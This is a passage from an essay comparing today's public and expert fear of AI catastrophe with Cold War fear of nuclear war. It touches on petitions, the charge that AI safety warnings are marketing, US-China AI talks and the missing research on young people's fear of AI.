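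The public has been slower to sign. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had over 50,000 signatures; the freeze campaign collected 2.3 million. But the freeze had thousands of volunteers collecting signatures in person, and people sign more readily when a neighbor asks.

### Is the alarm a form of marketing?

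Amodei had already warned in January of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-scale damage, in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. Quartz thought the essay read partly as a "positioning statement". Critics suspect that a company makes its product sound powerful by calling it dangerous, and that the rules it asks for will hurt its rivals more than itself. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, calls this a familiar critique and rejects it, because she thinks Amodei feels obliged to describe what is coming.

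The critics have some evidence. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in July defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later Anthropic published its own position. Amodei warned that such models could help authoritarian governments and attackers, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a rival trains its model on the output of another company's. Anthropic insists it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models. Still, the measures Amodei considers safest would also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell whether safety or commercial interest was the original reason for them.

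Ted Tremper, another of the film's producers, finds it odd that AI executives say openly that their products could be catastrophic, when manufacturers of asbestos and leaded gasoline hid the worst effects of theirs. He also thinks the executives are hyping it. The same executive can do both, and it would be a mistake to judge how dangerous AI is from either. Adelson and Finn made a similar mistake about the peace movement if they thought that identifying who had frightened the children would show that the fear was groundless.

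Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the warning in the January essay, because the evaluators could embarrass the company or delay a product. The commitment became less of a sacrifice when Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, but an agreement would need matching promises.

### Presidents without a diary

The film *The AI Doc* also treats nuclear diplomacy as a model. According to eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026), the film's remedies include having the superpowers agree on global norms, as they did for nuclear weapons, and having the public pressure them to do so.

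US President Donald Trump has so far resisted that pressure. In late September, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology executives on internal controls and outside auditors.

In the same week, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. Like the 1963 hotline, which didn't limit any weapons, the channel doesn't limit AI.

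Trump's refusal to slow down could mean that he thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, or that he fears one but fears losing to China more. His public statements fit both explanations. If he accepted a limit that bound China equally, that would suggest the second.

Nothing as revealing as Reagan's diary has come out about Trump or Xi. This is only weak evidence that they feel no dread, because the best evidence about earlier leaders took years to appear. Kennedy ordered the people at his 1961 briefing not to reveal even its subject. In November 1983 the White House gave the public the impression that *The Day After* had strengthened Reagan's belief in his policy, and did not disclose that the film had depressed him.

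An adviser who wanted to frighten a president about AI would have a harder job than Kennedy's briefers, because the president could get a second opinion that described a completely different scenario.

### Asking young people about AI

In the early 1980s psychiatrists surveyed thousands of children about the bomb and testified before Congress. There seems to be no comparable research on AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a representative sample of young people how often they fear an AI catastrophe, or followed frightened ones to see how they fared. There also seems to be no good study of how often the fear comes up in therapy. Pew found that young American adults are increasingly wary of AI, but they may be wary because of jobs or fake videos rather than catastrophe.

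One existing survey shows how easily the faults of Cold War surveys could return. Researchers at Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, searched the internet for worries about AI, compiled them into a list, and used it to question 403 people about their concerns. This is a sensible way to learn which worries people find most serious once they see them, but it can't show how many people had those worries beforehand. The Californian list of 20 worries had the same limitation in 1983.

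Experts' answers about having children can also mislead. Roher, who went on to become a father, asks his experts whether they want children, and Inskeep (2026) plays some of their answers in *Expert talks about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence*. Dan Hendrycks wants to "get through this critical period" first. Eliezer Yudkowsky would have children "in some other world than this world". *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* quotes Harris saying in the film that he has friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". These answers are as striking as anything the Boston teenagers said in the 1980s, and as hard to generalize from, because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely than others to work on preventing one.

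He also told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and was struggling to "compartmentalize" what he had learned. Caldicott seems to have compartmentalized by sewing and baking cakes. A therapist whose patient described the same fear would have no research on whether it was likely to pass, and would have to find out what else the patient was afraid of.

Suppose Helen's sixteen-year-old granddaughter tells a school counselor that AI is going to kill everyone. She may be anxious about everything, with AI only her latest worry. She may have given up on her schoolwork because she sees no future, which is closer to what Diamond and Bachman called despair. Or she may worry about AI often, argue about it with her friends and plan to study computer science so she can do something about it. She would get the same score in all three cases on a questionnaire that measured only how worried she was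 about AI.
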